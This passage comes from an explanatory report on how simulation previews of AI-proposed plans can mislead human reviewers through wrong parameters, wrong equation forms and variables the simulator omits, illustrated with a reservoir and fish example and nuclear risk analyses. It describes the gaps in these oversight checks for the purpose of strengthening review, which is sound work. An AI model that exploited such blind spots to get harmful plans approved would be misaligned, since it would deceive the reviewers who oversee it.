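# Model-form uncertainty and unrepresented variables in simulation previews of AI plans

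## What a simulation preview shows

A simulation preview is a computed forecast of what a plan would do if carried out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), scientists first ran computer simulations just after the Second World War, in meteorology and nuclear physics, and the practice has since spread through the natural and social sciences and engineering. More recently, AI systems have begun to write some of the plans, such as factory schedules, changes to data centres and edits to databases, and a simulator can forecast their effects beforehand. In this report, the planner is the AI system that proposes a plan, and the reviewer is the person, group or sometimes program that decides whether it may go ahead.

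A preview can mislead a reviewer because a number in the simulator is wrong, an equation has the wrong form, or the simulator leaves out something the plan affects. In the last case, the preview can omit the damage even if every figure in it is accurate.

### What a simulator computes

A simulator is a program that takes a starting state and a plan and computes later states. The state is a list of numbers that describe the system at one moment. Parameters are numbers that describe the system's lasting properties and usually stay fixed during a run. At each time step, the program uses equations to compute the next state from the current state, the parameters and the plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the result "a numerical picture of the evolution of the system's state".

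Consider an invented example, which will serve throughout. A dam holds back a reservoir, and an AI planner proposes how much water to release each day and through which of two outlets, an upper one near the surface or a lower one near the bottom. The goal is to keep the farms downstream supplied. The simulator tracks the stored volume V and the flow in the river below the dam, and it updates the volume once a day:

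V(next) = V + inflow − release − eV

The last term is evaporation, where e is the fraction of the stored water that evaporates in a day. With volumes in millions of cubic metres, suppose V = 100, the inflow is 10, the release is 15 and e = 0.002. Evaporation then removes 0.2, and the next day's volume is 94.8. Putting 94.8 back into the equation, with the same inflow and release, gives about 89.6 for the day after. The flow below the dam equals the release, 15 a day. A preview is the simulator's output for a proposed plan, shown to reviewers before approval. Here it would be a chart with one line for volume and one for flow.

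Real reservoir software calculates storage in much the same way. WEAP, a water-planning program, starts its monthly calculation with the previous month's storage, then subtracts evaporation, adds inflow and subtracts outflow, according to its manual page *River Reservoir Flows*.

The simulator in this example tracks volume and flow, which are its represented variables. An unrepresented variable is a quantity in the world that the simulator does not track in any form, such as the temperature of the water, the number of fish in the river, or the depth of mud on the reservoir bed. If the simulator also tracked stored heat, the average temperature would count as represented, because it can be calculated from volume and heat.

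Every simulator leaves things out. NASA (2026), in its handbook for models and simulations, describes models as "necessarily imperfect, incomplete, or abstract", partly because knowledge of the real system is limited and partly because a complete model would be too big for the computer. Analysts make much of the selection at the start. *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), a report by the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, uses the example of an aluminium rod striking an aluminium plate at high speed. Before choosing any equations, the analyst has to decide whether to predict the depth of the hole, the overall damage to the plate, the fine structure of the metal afterwards or the amount of material thrown backwards. The choice depends on whether the client wants to improve the projectile or the armour. With something as intricate as a car engine, the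 National Research Council adds, analysts often have to ignore or greatly simplify many of the pieces to get the program to run in a reasonable time.

This simplification isn't careless, but by NASA's definition it assumes that the change makes no important difference to the model's intended purposes. The engineers who built the reservoir simulator may have intended it for questions about supply, for which water temperature hardly matters. If a planner later uses the same program to compare outlets, that assumption may no longer hold, even though the program will run exactly as before.

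### How reviewers use a preview

In *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions*, Ko and Lin (2026) built a review system for four virtual production lines on which robot arms sort surgical instruments. An operator uses ordinary language to request a change, and a language model turns the request into structured requirements. The system generates a small batch of candidate strategies, then runs them in a simulator that records events, instrument placements and throughput. It discards any candidate that breaks a mandatory constraint and ranks the rest by how close they come to the throughput target. The operator sees the top-ranked candidate and the results of the checks, and may accept it, revise it or cancel.

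Ko and Lin ran 28 fixed test cases through this workflow, and 18 went as expected. The system intercepted seven of eight invalid inputs and rejected two batches of candidates for failing the throughput constraint, the kind of error a preview is meant to catch. In another case, the language model mistranslated a priority rule, and the faulty version still went into the simulator. A preview describes the plan that was simulated, so a reviewer has to check separately that it matches the plan that was requested. The tests also provide little evidence of how well the simulator predicts a real production line, since Ko and Lin leave the comparison with physical equipment for later work.

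Software can also review an AI's plan. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a data-centre design in which a simulator checks every change an optimising agent proposes before it reaches the equipment. The simulator checks power balance, thermal margins, network delay and compliance with regulations. If a plan fails, the agent tries again under a tighter constraint. The stated benefit is that the equipment is never exposed to an unvalidated action, but "validated" here means only that the action passed these checks. They do not cover, for example, how much noise the cooling fans make for the neighbours.

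Approval is also limited in time, because the state a plan starts from can change. *APEX* (2026), a paper on production scheduling with AI assistance, proposes that an authorised person release one specific version of a plan and that the software then check whether the plan's starting state still applies. The dam calls for the same caution, because a preview that starts from V = 100 is a poor guide if a storm has since filled the reservoir.

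The argument for previewing AI agents' actions on software is that those actions can have delayed consequences. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) opens with an agent that writes and runs a database migration, a change to how a database stores its records. The harm occurs one or two steps after the command, so a reviewer who reads only the command may miss it. A forecast of the resulting state, including indirect effects, would give grounds for rejecting the command or postponing the decision.

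Simulation previews come from different kinds of simulator. Physical models solve equations that express known laws. Flow simulators, for example, solve the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, a standard case in the survey by Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin AI*. A digital twin models one particular system, such as a single wind turbine, and is updated with data from that system. A learned world model is a simulator trained on data to predict how actions change the world. Some are language models prompted to predict an action's results.

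A wrong forecast of any kind can do harm through the decision it supports. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examines systems that use world models to judge an agent's actions before the agent takes them, and finds that even reliable predictions may fail to shape decisions as intended.

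### Three ways for the reservoir preview to fail

Nobody knows the evaporation fraction e exactly. If it lies between 0.001 and 0.004, the next day's volume lies between 94.9 and 94.6. This is parameter uncertainty: not knowing the right value of a number in the simulator's equations. A preview can show it fairly well by running the plan with several values of e and drawing a band instead of a line.

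Water evaporates from its surface, so the true loss depends on the reservoir's surface area, and eV has the wrong form. The methods in *Evaporation and Precipitation*, from the manual for the river-modelling program RiverWare, multiply an evaporation rate by the surface area, which the program looks up from the water level. If a reservoir with vertical walls loses half its water, its surface area stays the same and so, in the same weather, does the loss, but eV halves, so no single value of e is right at both levels. Model-form uncertainty, also called structural uncertainty, is uncertainty about whether the equations themselves have the right form.

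Water from the invented dam's lower outlet is cold, and cold water can kill fish. According to *Cold water pollution*, a page by the primary industries department of New South Wales, Australia (NSW DPI), releases from the bottom of large dams can lower river temperatures by 8 to 12°C in spring and summer. When fisheries researchers at Burrendong Dam compared young silver perch in warm and cold channels, all the fish survived at 18 to 24°C and a quarter survived at 12 to 14°C. The simulator has no variable for temperature or fish. Its equation uses only the total release, so a plan that sends 15 through the lower outlet and a plan that sends 15 through the upper outlet both give 94.8. Neither a better value of e nor a better evaporation formula would distinguish the two plans.

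### Side effects, and where they drop out of view

The dead fish are a side effect, a change the plan causes that is not part of its goal. Side effects can be welcome, as when a summer release happens to suit canoeists. Reviewers worry about negative side effects, which *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones. The paper attributes them to the agent's model and objective focusing on some aspects of the environment while its actions affect others. For example, a self-driving car that drives through puddles at full speed may keep its travel time short but splash pedestrians.

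When a reviewer approves a plan and an unexpected harm follows, there are three separate questions to ask: whether the simulator tracked the affected quantity, whether the preview displayed it, and whether the reviewer counted the change as a harm. The remedies for these failures have little in common, though people tend to describe all three by saying that the simulation "missed" something.

Users can often choose which variables a simulation tracks and displays. RiverWare's *Water Quality Overview* describes a program in which temperature is one of several optional quantities that the user switches on together with a tick-box. Clearing the box stops the program from computing water quality and hides the methods for it, although the earlier selections stay in the file. A second tick-box adds details of the water-quality calculation to a diagnostic window, which by default covers only water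 quantity. The user can also choose whether the program computes water quality during the run or only at the end. If it does so at the end, the rules that set the releases cannot refer to temperature, because no temperatures exist yet. A reviewer could then see a good temperature chart for a plan whose release rules took no account of temperature.

If the simulator already computes a quantity, showing it takes little more than adding a line to the chart. Adding a quantity that the simulator does not track takes more work, as with water temperature in HEC-ResSim, the reservoir program of the US Army Corps of Engineers. In *HEC ResSim Water Temperature Model Platform (WTMP)*, a review panel (Wells, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) described the program's use for reservoir flow as well established and its temperature modelling as only recently developed. To compute temperature, the program needs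 air pressure, air temperature, humidity, sunlight, cloud and wind, which cannot be worked out from volume and flow. The panel also cautioned that the temperature model suits only runs of a year or less that start in spring, when the reservoir has already settled into warm and cold layers. Representing a new variable therefore requires someone to write equations and collect data, and it brings more uncertain parameters and doubtful equations into the model.

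A preview can display a harmful effect without the reviewer recognizing the harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of a robot that observes the scratch it has made on a wall but cannot tell that the scratch is undesirable. Human reviewers can miss harm in the same way. Suppose that a farm track crosses the river below the invented dam and floods whenever the flow goes above 12. The preview shows a flow of 15 on every day of the plan. A reviewer who is thinking about irrigation sees 15 as good and approves the plan, although the people who use the track could have explained the problem from the same chart.

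## Uncertain parameters and wrong equations

The reservoir simulator contains an uncertain number, the evaporation fraction e, and a formula that may be wrong, eV. Analysts have routine ways of dealing with the number, but the formula is harder to deal with. They usually estimate e by fitting the simulator to measurements. When the formula is wrong, the fit gives a wrong value for e, and more measurements narrow the estimate around that wrong value.

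### Carrying an uncertain number through the simulator

To show parameter uncertainty in a preview, the analyst first specifies the parameter's plausible values and how likely each one is. The program then repeatedly draws a value at random from that distribution, runs the whole plan with it and stores the result. The spread of the stored results is the output uncertainty that comes from not knowing the parameter. For the reservoir, suppose the plan runs for ten days with the same inflow of 10 and release of 15. The volume ends at 49.2 if e is 0.001 and at 47.0 if e is 0.004. The two runs differ by only 0.3 on the first day, so the chart would show a band that starts thin and widens to about 2.3.

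In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), Kennedy and O'Hagan warned that random draws become impractical when each run takes a lot of computation. One option that needs fewer runs is Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into slices of equal probability and samples once from each slice, so even fifty runs cover every range evenly. Another is to fit an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the simulator, to a limited number of runs and use it for the rest.

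Many simulators now contain parts trained on data, such as a forecast of customer demand or a stand-in for a routing rule. Ghasemloo, Eckman and Li (2026), in *Quantifying and Attributing Submodel Uncertainty in Stochastic Simulation Models and Digital Twins*, call these parts submodels and carry their uncertainty through in much the same way. One of their methods is bootstrapping, in which the analyst resamples the training data with replacement, refits the submodel, runs the simulator, and repeats the process. If the analyst fits each submodel only once and then repeats the run, the results reflect the simulator's random noise but not the uncertainty in the submodel, so the interval can be too narrow. Even with refitting, if every version of the submodel errs in the same direction, the spread stays small while the centre is wrong. Ghasemloo and colleagues offer a way to estimate this bias,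 but it needs output from the real system for comparison.

The plausible values of e usually come from calibration, which means adjusting the unknown parameters until the simulator's output fits past measurements. Traditionally, the analyst then runs the simulator with the best-fitting values as though they were exactly right. Kennedy and O'Hagan objected that these values are only estimates, and that the forecast should also reflect the remaining doubt about them. They also wanted the forecast to allow for the possibility that no value is right.

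### What remains at the best values

Their method treats every measurement as a sum:

observation = simulator output at the best parameters + discrepancy + measurement error

The discrepancy is the difference between reality and the simulator's output at the best parameter values. Suppose the simulator with the best possible e predicts a volume of 94.8 for tomorrow, the true volume is 94.4, and the gauge at the dam reads 94.3. The discrepancy is −0.4 and the measurement error is −0.1, but the engineers see only the total, −0.5. The discrepancy is the part of this total that reflects model-form uncertainty, because it is the error that a wrong equation causes in the output.

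Kennedy and O'Hagan call discrepancy "model inadequacy". Passages in UQ4Covid's *Uncertainty quantification (UQ) glossary* show that they saw a difficulty with the definition. If no parameter value gives perfect predictions, it is unclear what makes one of them the "true" value. O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, answers by separating physical parameters, which mean something outside the simulator, from tuning parameters, which people adjust only to improve the fit. The speed at which a machine turns effort into work is a physical parameter. The e in the reservoir equation is closer to a tuning parameter, since hardly any reservoir loses the same fraction of its water at every level.

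Besides parameter uncertainty, model inadequacy and observation error, Kennedy and O'Hagan list three other sources of uncertainty. Residual variability means that the real process may not repeat exactly under the same conditions. Parametric variability comes from inputs that are not fixed in advance, such as next week's inflow. Code uncertainty is uncertainty about what the simulator would output at settings where it has not been run. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, uses a coarser list of parameter, model and completeness uncertainty, the last of which is uncertainty about what an analysis leaves out.

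### The simple machine

To see what happens when an analyst calibrates a wrong equation and ignores the discrepancy, it helps to have an example in which the truth is available. O'Hagan and Jenný Brynjarsdóttir studied one at length, and O'Hagan sets it out in his 2014 lecture. A machine turns an amount of effort x into an amount of work y. The simulator says y = bx, where b is the rate of conversion when nothing goes to waste. The true rate is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, and proportionally more at higher effort:

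y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

At x = 1, the real machine does 0.62 units of work, and the simulator with the correct b predicts 0.65. At x = 6, the machine does 3.0 and the simulator predicts 3.9.

An analyst who trusts the simulator will collect measurements of x and y and fit the best straight line through the origin. O'Hagan did this for three ranges of effort and several sample sizes. The table gives the fitted b, with its standard deviation in brackets.

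| Range of effort | 11 observations | 31 observations | 91 observations | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.605 (0) |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.565 (0) |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 (0.023) | 0.529 (0.011) | 0.528 (0.007) | 0.529 (0) |

In the bottom row, the estimate hardly changes as the data grow, but its standard deviation shrinks. The true value, 0.65, is about five standard deviations from the estimate with 11 observations and more than seventeen with 91. An analyst who read these figures in the usual way would become more certain of a wrong number as the data grew. The one entry near 0.65, from 31 observations at low effort, is close by chance, because unlimited data from the same range give 0.605.

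Each row also has its own limit. The real ratio of work to effort falls from 0.65 near x = 0 to 0.50 at x = 6, and the best straight line depends on which part of that decline the data cover.

In O'Hagan's other example, an object placed in a hot medium heats up, then cools as the medium cools. The simulator has the wrong curve for the cooling. When he fitted it to 91 early measurements, it predicted a peak temperature of 19.4 at time 5.0, but the true peak is 12.2 at time 2.2. Fitting it to measurements from a longer period gave a much better peak, 11.9 at time 2.5, but a worse estimate of the initial heating rate. The true rate is 10, and the estimate rose from 10.6 to 12.8. A wrong simulator can therefore predict better with a parameter value that is further from the truth, so a good fit to past data doesn't establish that the parameters are right.

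The same thing can happen at the dam. Suppose the reservoir has vertical walls and, in steady weather, loses 0.2 a day at any level. The engineers calibrate the simulator over several years in which the reservoir was nearly full, and find that e lies between 0.0019 and 0.0021. Then a drought leaves the volume at 25, and the planner proposes releasing exactly as much water as flows in for sixty days. The preview shows a final volume between 22.0 and 22.3, but the real reservoir ends at 13. The predicted range is narrow because the engineers had plenty of data, but all of it came from a nearly full reservoir.

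### Adding a discrepancy term

The remedy that Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed is to put the discrepancy into the fit. For the simple machine, the equation becomes

observation = bx + d(x) + measurement error

where d(x) is an unknown curve. To estimate a whole curve, the analyst has to assume something about it beforehand, and the usual assumption is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves. It makes the discrepancy similar at similar values of x, and it lets the estimate drift back towards zero where there are no observations.

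O'Hagan reports that with this term in place, the range of credible values for b becomes much wider, and extra data no longer make the analyst more confident of a wrong value. However, this range still misses 0.65. The method predicts well, at least within the observed values of x. With observations between 0 and 4, the forecast of the work done at x = 1.5 is good and improves with more data, because measurements on both sides show how far the machine falls short of the line. At x = 6, more data do not help, since all of them lie below 4. O'Hagan judges the forecast there still acceptable, but it gets worse as x increases.

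The analyst cannot separate b from the discrepancy using the data, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. At x = 4, the machine does 2.17. If b = 0.65, the line gives 2.60 and the discrepancy must be −0.43. If b = 0.50, the line gives 2.00 and the discrepancy must be +0.17. The same adjustment works at every x, so for any b there is a curve d(x) that makes the line plus d(x) match reality exactly. Even unlimited measurements between 0 and 4 would not determine b.

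Inside that range, both versions give the same total. Far outside it, the estimated discrepancy fades to zero, leaving only the line. At x = 10, the line would give 6.5 with the first value of b and 5.0 with the second, while the machine's actual value is 4.3.

Only knowledge from outside the data can decide between fits that match the data equally well. For the machine, an engineer can say that there is no loss at zero effort and that friction only takes work away. O'Hagan built this into the fit by requiring the discrepancy to start at zero, with no slope, and then go downwards. He concluded that better knowledge of this kind improves the chance of getting both b and the forecasts right, but that forecasts outside the data need even more of it. At the dam, a survey of the reservoir's shape would help a great deal, because it shows how the surface area changes at water levels where nobody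 has yet measured evaporation.

A fitted discrepancy curve may have less physical meaning than it appears to. mogp-emulator's *Discussion*, a page of documentation for emulator software, says that the discrepancy has no "true" value and is a tool for representing a very complex difference in a simple way. In a preview, the discrepancy is used to turn a statement about the simulator into an estimate about the world. Thompson and Smith argue in *Escape from model land* that decisions are more robust when they rest on best estimates of real quantities than on optimal quantities from an imperfect simulation. In the drought example, a useful band would show where the real reservoir may end up, and a realistic one would be several times wider than the band from e alone.

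### Experiments on the simulator itself

If the data cannot determine the size of the discrepancy, modellers may be able to estimate part of it beforehand. Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025), in *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*, divide the discrepancy into two parts. Internal discrepancy is what analysts can assess by experimenting on the simulator. External discrepancy is the rest, including processes the modellers know they have omitted and gaps in their understanding of the science.

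The experiments relax the program's simplifications to learn how much difference they make. The reservoir simulator uses the same e every day, treats the starting volume as exact and calculates once a day. An analyst could let e change with the weather, vary the starting volume within the gauge's accuracy, or calculate hourly. This more elaborate version isn't meant to replace the simulator, and it may be too slow or too hard to fit.

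Goldstein and colleagues lay out the procedure in seven steps:

1. Choose one setting of the parameters and a collection of disturbances to the simplifications, each as large as the modellers think realistic.
2. Run the simulator once under each disturbance.
3. For every output, calculate the average shift from the undisturbed run and the spread of the results.
4. Repeat this at other parameter settings. If the results are much alike, their average will do.
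5. If they differ, build an emulator that gives the shift and spread at any setting.
6. Use the same runs to find out which errors go together, for example whether a volume that comes out too high on day 5 tends also to be too high on day 10.
7. Add the shift and the spread to the emulator of the simulator itself.

They tried this on a textbook predator-prey model with three fixed rates. The "real" data came from a more complicated program with random events, slightly different starting populations and rates that changed slowly. They ran the simple model 750 times and kept the 60 runs that matched the first rise and fall of the populations to within a crude allowance of 15%. Then they varied the starting populations and let the rates drift. Errors from the starting populations were larger at first, and errors from the drifting rates sometimes overtook them later. The combined error was well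 below 15%.

The experiments also helped with forecasting. In the disturbed runs, errors at the first population peak were correlated with errors at the second, so Goldstein and colleagues used the simulator's error at the first peak to correct its forecast of the second. The corrected forecasts were more accurate. The simple machine's predictions beyond x = 4 could not be corrected this way, because nothing connected the discrepancy there with the discrepancy within the range of the data.

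This test is favourable, however, because the team built drifting rates into its artificial reality and then chose drifting rates as one of the disturbances, although with a different mathematical form. Modellers of a real river would have to guess which simplifications matter. The total also included an external discrepancy of 2% of the output, which the team simply assumed.

Goldstein and colleagues reason about external discrepancy by imagining a better simulator, which they call the reified model. It includes all the refinements to the science and the calculations that the modellers can foresee, so they could describe no pattern in its remaining error. Nobody can run it, but modellers can say how its output would probably differ from the present simulator's. If the present output is roughly a + bx, the reified model's output might be a* + b*x, where a* and b* are uncertain numbers centred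 on a and b. The modellers decide how far b* could be from b to express their belief that better science might change how strongly the output responds to x. A simple percentage error added to the output would leave that response unchanged.

When modellers suspect a particular flaw, they can be more specific. Goldstein and Rougier had earlier done this for a model of the Atlantic's circulation that divides the ocean into compartments. They added a notional compartment for flow the model did not capture and worked out how it would affect the others.

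These are judgements rather than measurements, and a reviewer can reasonably ask who made them. The boundary between internal and external discrepancy also depends partly on the team's circumstances, since Goldstein and colleagues count an experiment as external if the team lacks the time, expertise or resources to run it. A large external discrepancy may mean that the science is poorly understood, or just that the team had too little time.

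### How much a wrong form can matter

Evidence on the relative size of model and parameter uncertainty is limited. The boldest claim comes from nuclear safety. In *Propagating Uncertainty in Phenomenological Analysis into Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, El-Shanawany cites two earlier studies and says that model uncertainty in those cases was orders of magnitude larger than parameter uncertainty. El-Shanawany gives the success criteria for auxiliary feedwater pumps as the example but quotes no figures.

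A success criterion states which equipment has to work for a safety system to do its job, such as at least one pump out of three. It determines the shape of the fault tree, the diagram that safety analysts use to calculate the chance of system failure from the chances of equipment failure. *Incorporating Success Criteria Uncertainty Into PSA* (El-Shanawany, 2012) proposes giving weights to several possible fault trees, for example 0.95 to one and 0.05 to another.

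Such a choice could affect the result more than any doubt about the pumps' reliability. Suppose each of the three pumps fails to start one time in a thousand, independently of the others. If one working pump is enough, the system fails only when all three fail, with a probability of one in a billion. If two are needed, the system fails when any two pumps fail, and the probability is about 3,000 times higher, or three in a million. Doubling every pump's failure rate raises the one-in-a-billion figure only eightfold, while giving the stricter criterion a weight of just 5% raises it to about 150 times its original value.

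But if there is also a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a shared cause disables all the pumps together, a figure El-Shanawany uses in a two-pump example, that chance is much larger than everything else, and moving to the stricter criterion raises the total by only 3%. So the claim of "orders of magnitude" is believable for some systems and quite wrong for others that look similar on paper.

One of the two cited studies, an article by Reinert and Apostolakis, also provides weak support. Reinert's master's thesis, which Apostolakis supervised, has the same title, *Including model uncertainty in risk-informed decision-making*. According to the thesis abstract, the method is not appropriate for uncertainties that change a model's structure, such as success criteria. In a case study of a proposed change to a plant's licence, Reinert found four important events with well-known model uncertainties,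 but the decision was fairly insensitive to them. For three of the four, the true probability would have to be 100 to 10,000 times the modelled one to become important to the decision.

The nuclear work clearly shows that an analyst can carefully quantify the uncertainty in a number without doing the same for the formula that uses it. El-Shanawany estimated the chance that an operator fails to start a nitrogen injection in time. The standard analysis assumes a cautious three hours for the task. Spreading the available time over four periods between 3 and 24 hours lowered the estimated chance of failure from 0.001 to 0.00065. El-Shanawany chose an exponential curve to relate time to failure, mainly for its simplicity. El-Shanawany acknowledges at the end of the paper that the correct form is unknown, but the 0.00065 estimate does not account for that uncertainty.

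### Could a wrong equation be a missing parameter?

Doubt about a formula can be turned into doubt about a number. Suppose eV in the reservoir equation is replaced with cVᵖ, where c and p are both unknown. With p = 1 this is the old formula. With p = 0 the evaporation loss is the same at every level, which is right for a reservoir with vertical walls, and p = 2/3 is right for one shaped like a cone standing on its tip. The analyst can now treat doubt about the form of the evaporation term as doubt about p, drawing values of p and running the plan many times, just as with e. A choice between entirely different formulas can also become a parameter, a switch that selects one of them. Analysts who run several rival models side by side are in effect trying the switch's settings.

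The label an uncertainty gets therefore depends on how someone chose to write the simulator, but whether any parameter setting would make the equations right does not depend on the label. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, use this to distinguish parameter uncertainty, where the model has the same mathematical structure as the real system and the analyst lacks only the values, from structural error, where no set of values will perfect the model. Smith (2018), in *On the Impact(s) of Structural Model Error on Simulation Modelling*, calls reducing imprecision in parameters and starting states "daunting but tractable" as long as there is no structural error. More data will normally lead towards the right setting if one exists, and otherwise to something like the bottom row of O'Hagan's table.

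Adding a parameter does not guarantee that a correct setting exists. If the analyst of the simple machine notices the curvature and changes the simulator to y = bx + cx², unlimited, error-free data at efforts between 0 and 4 would give b = 0.642 and c = −0.0254. The new curve would stay within 0.005 of the real machine over that range. But at an effort of 20 it predicts 2.7, while the machine does 6.5, and above about 25 it predicts negative work. If the analyst had chosen y = bx/(1 + cx) instead, one setting would have matched the machine exactly, and the same data would have identified it. With ordinary measurement error, however, the data would hardly distinguish the two formulas. O'Hagan remarks that it takes a lot of data to see any curvature in this machine.

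A fitted value that changes with the range of the data, by more than chance would explain, is a practical sign that the equation has the wrong form. The table shows such a change. People who keep a digital twin up to date might overlook it because they update parameters routinely. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, discusses re-estimating parameters and correcting model-form uncertainty under separate headings, and the dam shows why it is useful to separate them. If the engineers re-estimate e every week while the vertical-walled reservoir drains from 100 to 50, the estimate will rise gradually from 0.002 to 0.004 and the forecast for the next day will remain good. But a preview of a plan that takes the reservoir from 50 down to 25 will still be wrong, because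 the right value will be 0.008 by the time the reservoir reaches 25.

An uncertainty band covers only the numbers and formulas that the analyst varied between runs, so a list of those matters more to a reviewer than the label.

### When small errors in the equations grow

In the reservoir simulator, mistakes add up slowly. If two runs with the same e differ by 1 today, they will differ by 0.998 tomorrow, because the fuller reservoir loses slightly more water. Other systems magnify differences, and in those the form of the equations may matter much more. Frigg and colleagues claim that if a nonlinear model (one whose output isn't proportional to its input) has "only the slightest" structural error, its probability forecasts may no longer be a sound basis for decisions.

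Their illustration is a pond of fast-breeding fish. Let r be the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. A forecaster believes that from one week to the next

r(next) = 4r(1 − r)

The true rule in the story is a mixture, nine parts of this formula and one part of another with a similar shape:

r(next) = 0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³)

The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 in a single week. Because measurements of the pond are imprecise, the forecaster starts from 1,024 values of r consistent with the measurement. Frigg and colleagues moved all these values forward under each rule and compared the resulting distributions. After two and four weeks, the distributions overlapped fairly well. After eight weeks they barely overlapped, and the forecaster was giving high probability to things that did not happen and low probability to what did.

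This happens because the equation doubles small differences each week on average. Seven doublings turn a difference of 0.005 into 0.64, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Sensitivity to the starting state is called the butterfly effect, and forecasters can handle it by predicting probabilities instead of a single outcome. In the pond example, the probabilities from a forecaster who knew the true rule remained a fair guide throughout. Frigg and colleagues call sensitivity to the equations the hawkmoth effect, and they say it has no comparable remedy.

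Their claim has met strong opposition, largely because of what it would mean for climate science. *An antidote for hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2017) summarises a 2015 reply by Winsberg and Goodwin, who argue that the hawkmoth effect, even if it exists, does not threaten climate projections. A weather forecast starts from today's atmosphere and predicts a particular day, whereas a climate projection estimates how long-run averages will shift under, say, a given rise in greenhouse gases, and is meant to be independent of the starting state. In the pond, this would be the difference between predicting the number of fish in week eight and predicting the average over several years.

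Nabergall and colleagues also defend forecasts that do depend on the starting state. They find only two arguments for the hawkmoth effect. One is the pond example, though they note that its inventors rely on the other argument to prove that the effect is general. That argument uses mathematical results on structural stability, the property that small changes to a system's equations leave its overall pattern of behaviour the same. Many systems lack this property, but Nabergall and colleagues reply that its absence does not imply anything as bad as the butterfly effect, which in its usual strong form means that almost all nearby starting states lead to rapidly diverging futures. They say there is often no natural measure of how close two equations are, or of what "almost all" nearby equations would be. The absence of structural stability implies only that some slightly different equation would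 eventually lead somewhere else. This much weaker result does not show how soon a forecast fails, so it does not distinguish a forecast for the end of the decade from one for the end of the century.

Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that these criticisms fail. They argue that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle how well the model can produce probabilities for decisions. This conditional claim is easier to accept, but it leaves open how soon a particular simulator reaches that limit. The pond example proves that a small error per step does not guarantee a good forecast, but it cannot show that most nonlinear simulators behave the same way. The critics have the stronger argument on that point.

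Most previews of AI plans resemble weather forecasts more than climate projections, because they start from a particular state and predict what happens on particular days. Winsberg and Goodwin's defence therefore gives them little support. To start checking whether the pond's problem arises, an analyst can run the same plan under two slightly different formulas and see when the results diverge. For the ten-day reservoir plan, the formula eV with e = 0.002 gives a final volume of 48.5, and a constant loss of 0.2 a day gives 48.0.

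## Variables the simulator does not contain

A discrepancy term corrects a number that the simulator produces, such as the volume of the reservoir. The simulator does not produce a river temperature, so there is nothing to correct. An analyst could still write "temperature = 0 + discrepancy" and fit the discrepancy to thermometer readings, but the discrepancy would then be the entire temperature. The analyst would have added the missing variable by building a small statistical simulator of it, which requires someone to have thought of temperature and put a thermometer in the river.

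### Completeness uncertainty

*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains the NRC's list of parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. It deals with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which combines the chances of equipment failures, human errors and outside events into an estimate of how often a reactor would suffer serious damage. The list covers only gaps in the analysts' knowledge, which the guidance separates from randomness, such as whether a pump happens to fail tonight. For the NRC, model uncertainty arises where analysts could represent some part of the plant in several ways and have no consensus on which is right. Completeness uncertainty comes from contributors to risk that the assessment does not include.

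Some omissions are known. A plant may have no earthquake assessment, or its analysts may have chosen not to model accidents that happen while the reactor is shut down. Analysts may also leave out fires started by earthquakes, because they have limited resources and believe these fires add little to the risk. There is no agreed method for modelling some other factors, such as the ageing of equipment or the way a company is organised. Unknown omissions are failure mechanisms that nobody has recognised.

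The line between known and unknown omissions is not always clear. Drouin and colleagues' list of known omissions includes phenomena whose "potential existence has not been recognized", which seem to be unknown omissions. The difficulty is partly that one person can know about an omission that another does not. A fisheries biologist knows how cold water affects young perch, but the engineers who wrote the reservoir simulator may never have heard of the effect, in which case it is an unknown omission for them until they talk to the biologist.

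The difference matters because analysts can act on an omission they know of. They can extend the model or do a bounding analysis, a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that the missing item could not change the decision. At the dam, they could assume that all the water from the lower outlet is as cold as the coldest ever measured at the bottom of the reservoir, and ask a biologist whether the fish would survive that. If so, they don't need a temperature model. Drouin and colleagues point out that unrecognised failure mechanisms "cannot be addressed analytically". The NRC relies on other protections against them, such as safety margins.

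The NRC's concept needs some adjustment before it applies to previews. A PRA usually produces a few headline figures, such as the yearly chance of core damage. Leaving out a contributor makes those figures wrong, normally too low, but the model still includes the harm itself. The reservoir preview leaves out the harm, which is the death of fish, and adding it would not change the predicted volume.

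Analysts can study a model's parameters very thoroughly and still set aside the question of whether the model is complete, as in a study of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *SOARCA Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Long-Term Station Blackout Uncertainty Analysis* (Ghosh, Mattie and colleagues, 2014) simulates an accident in which the plant loses electric power for a long time and nobody manages to limit the damage. The team varied 21 parameters of the program that simulates the reactor and 350 parameters of the program that simulates the effects on people nearby. Of 900 runs of the reactor program, 865 finished. If the accident happens, the average resident within ten miles has a risk of between 3 in 100,000 and 4 in 10,000 of fatal cancer from it, leaving out the lowest and highest 5% of the runs.

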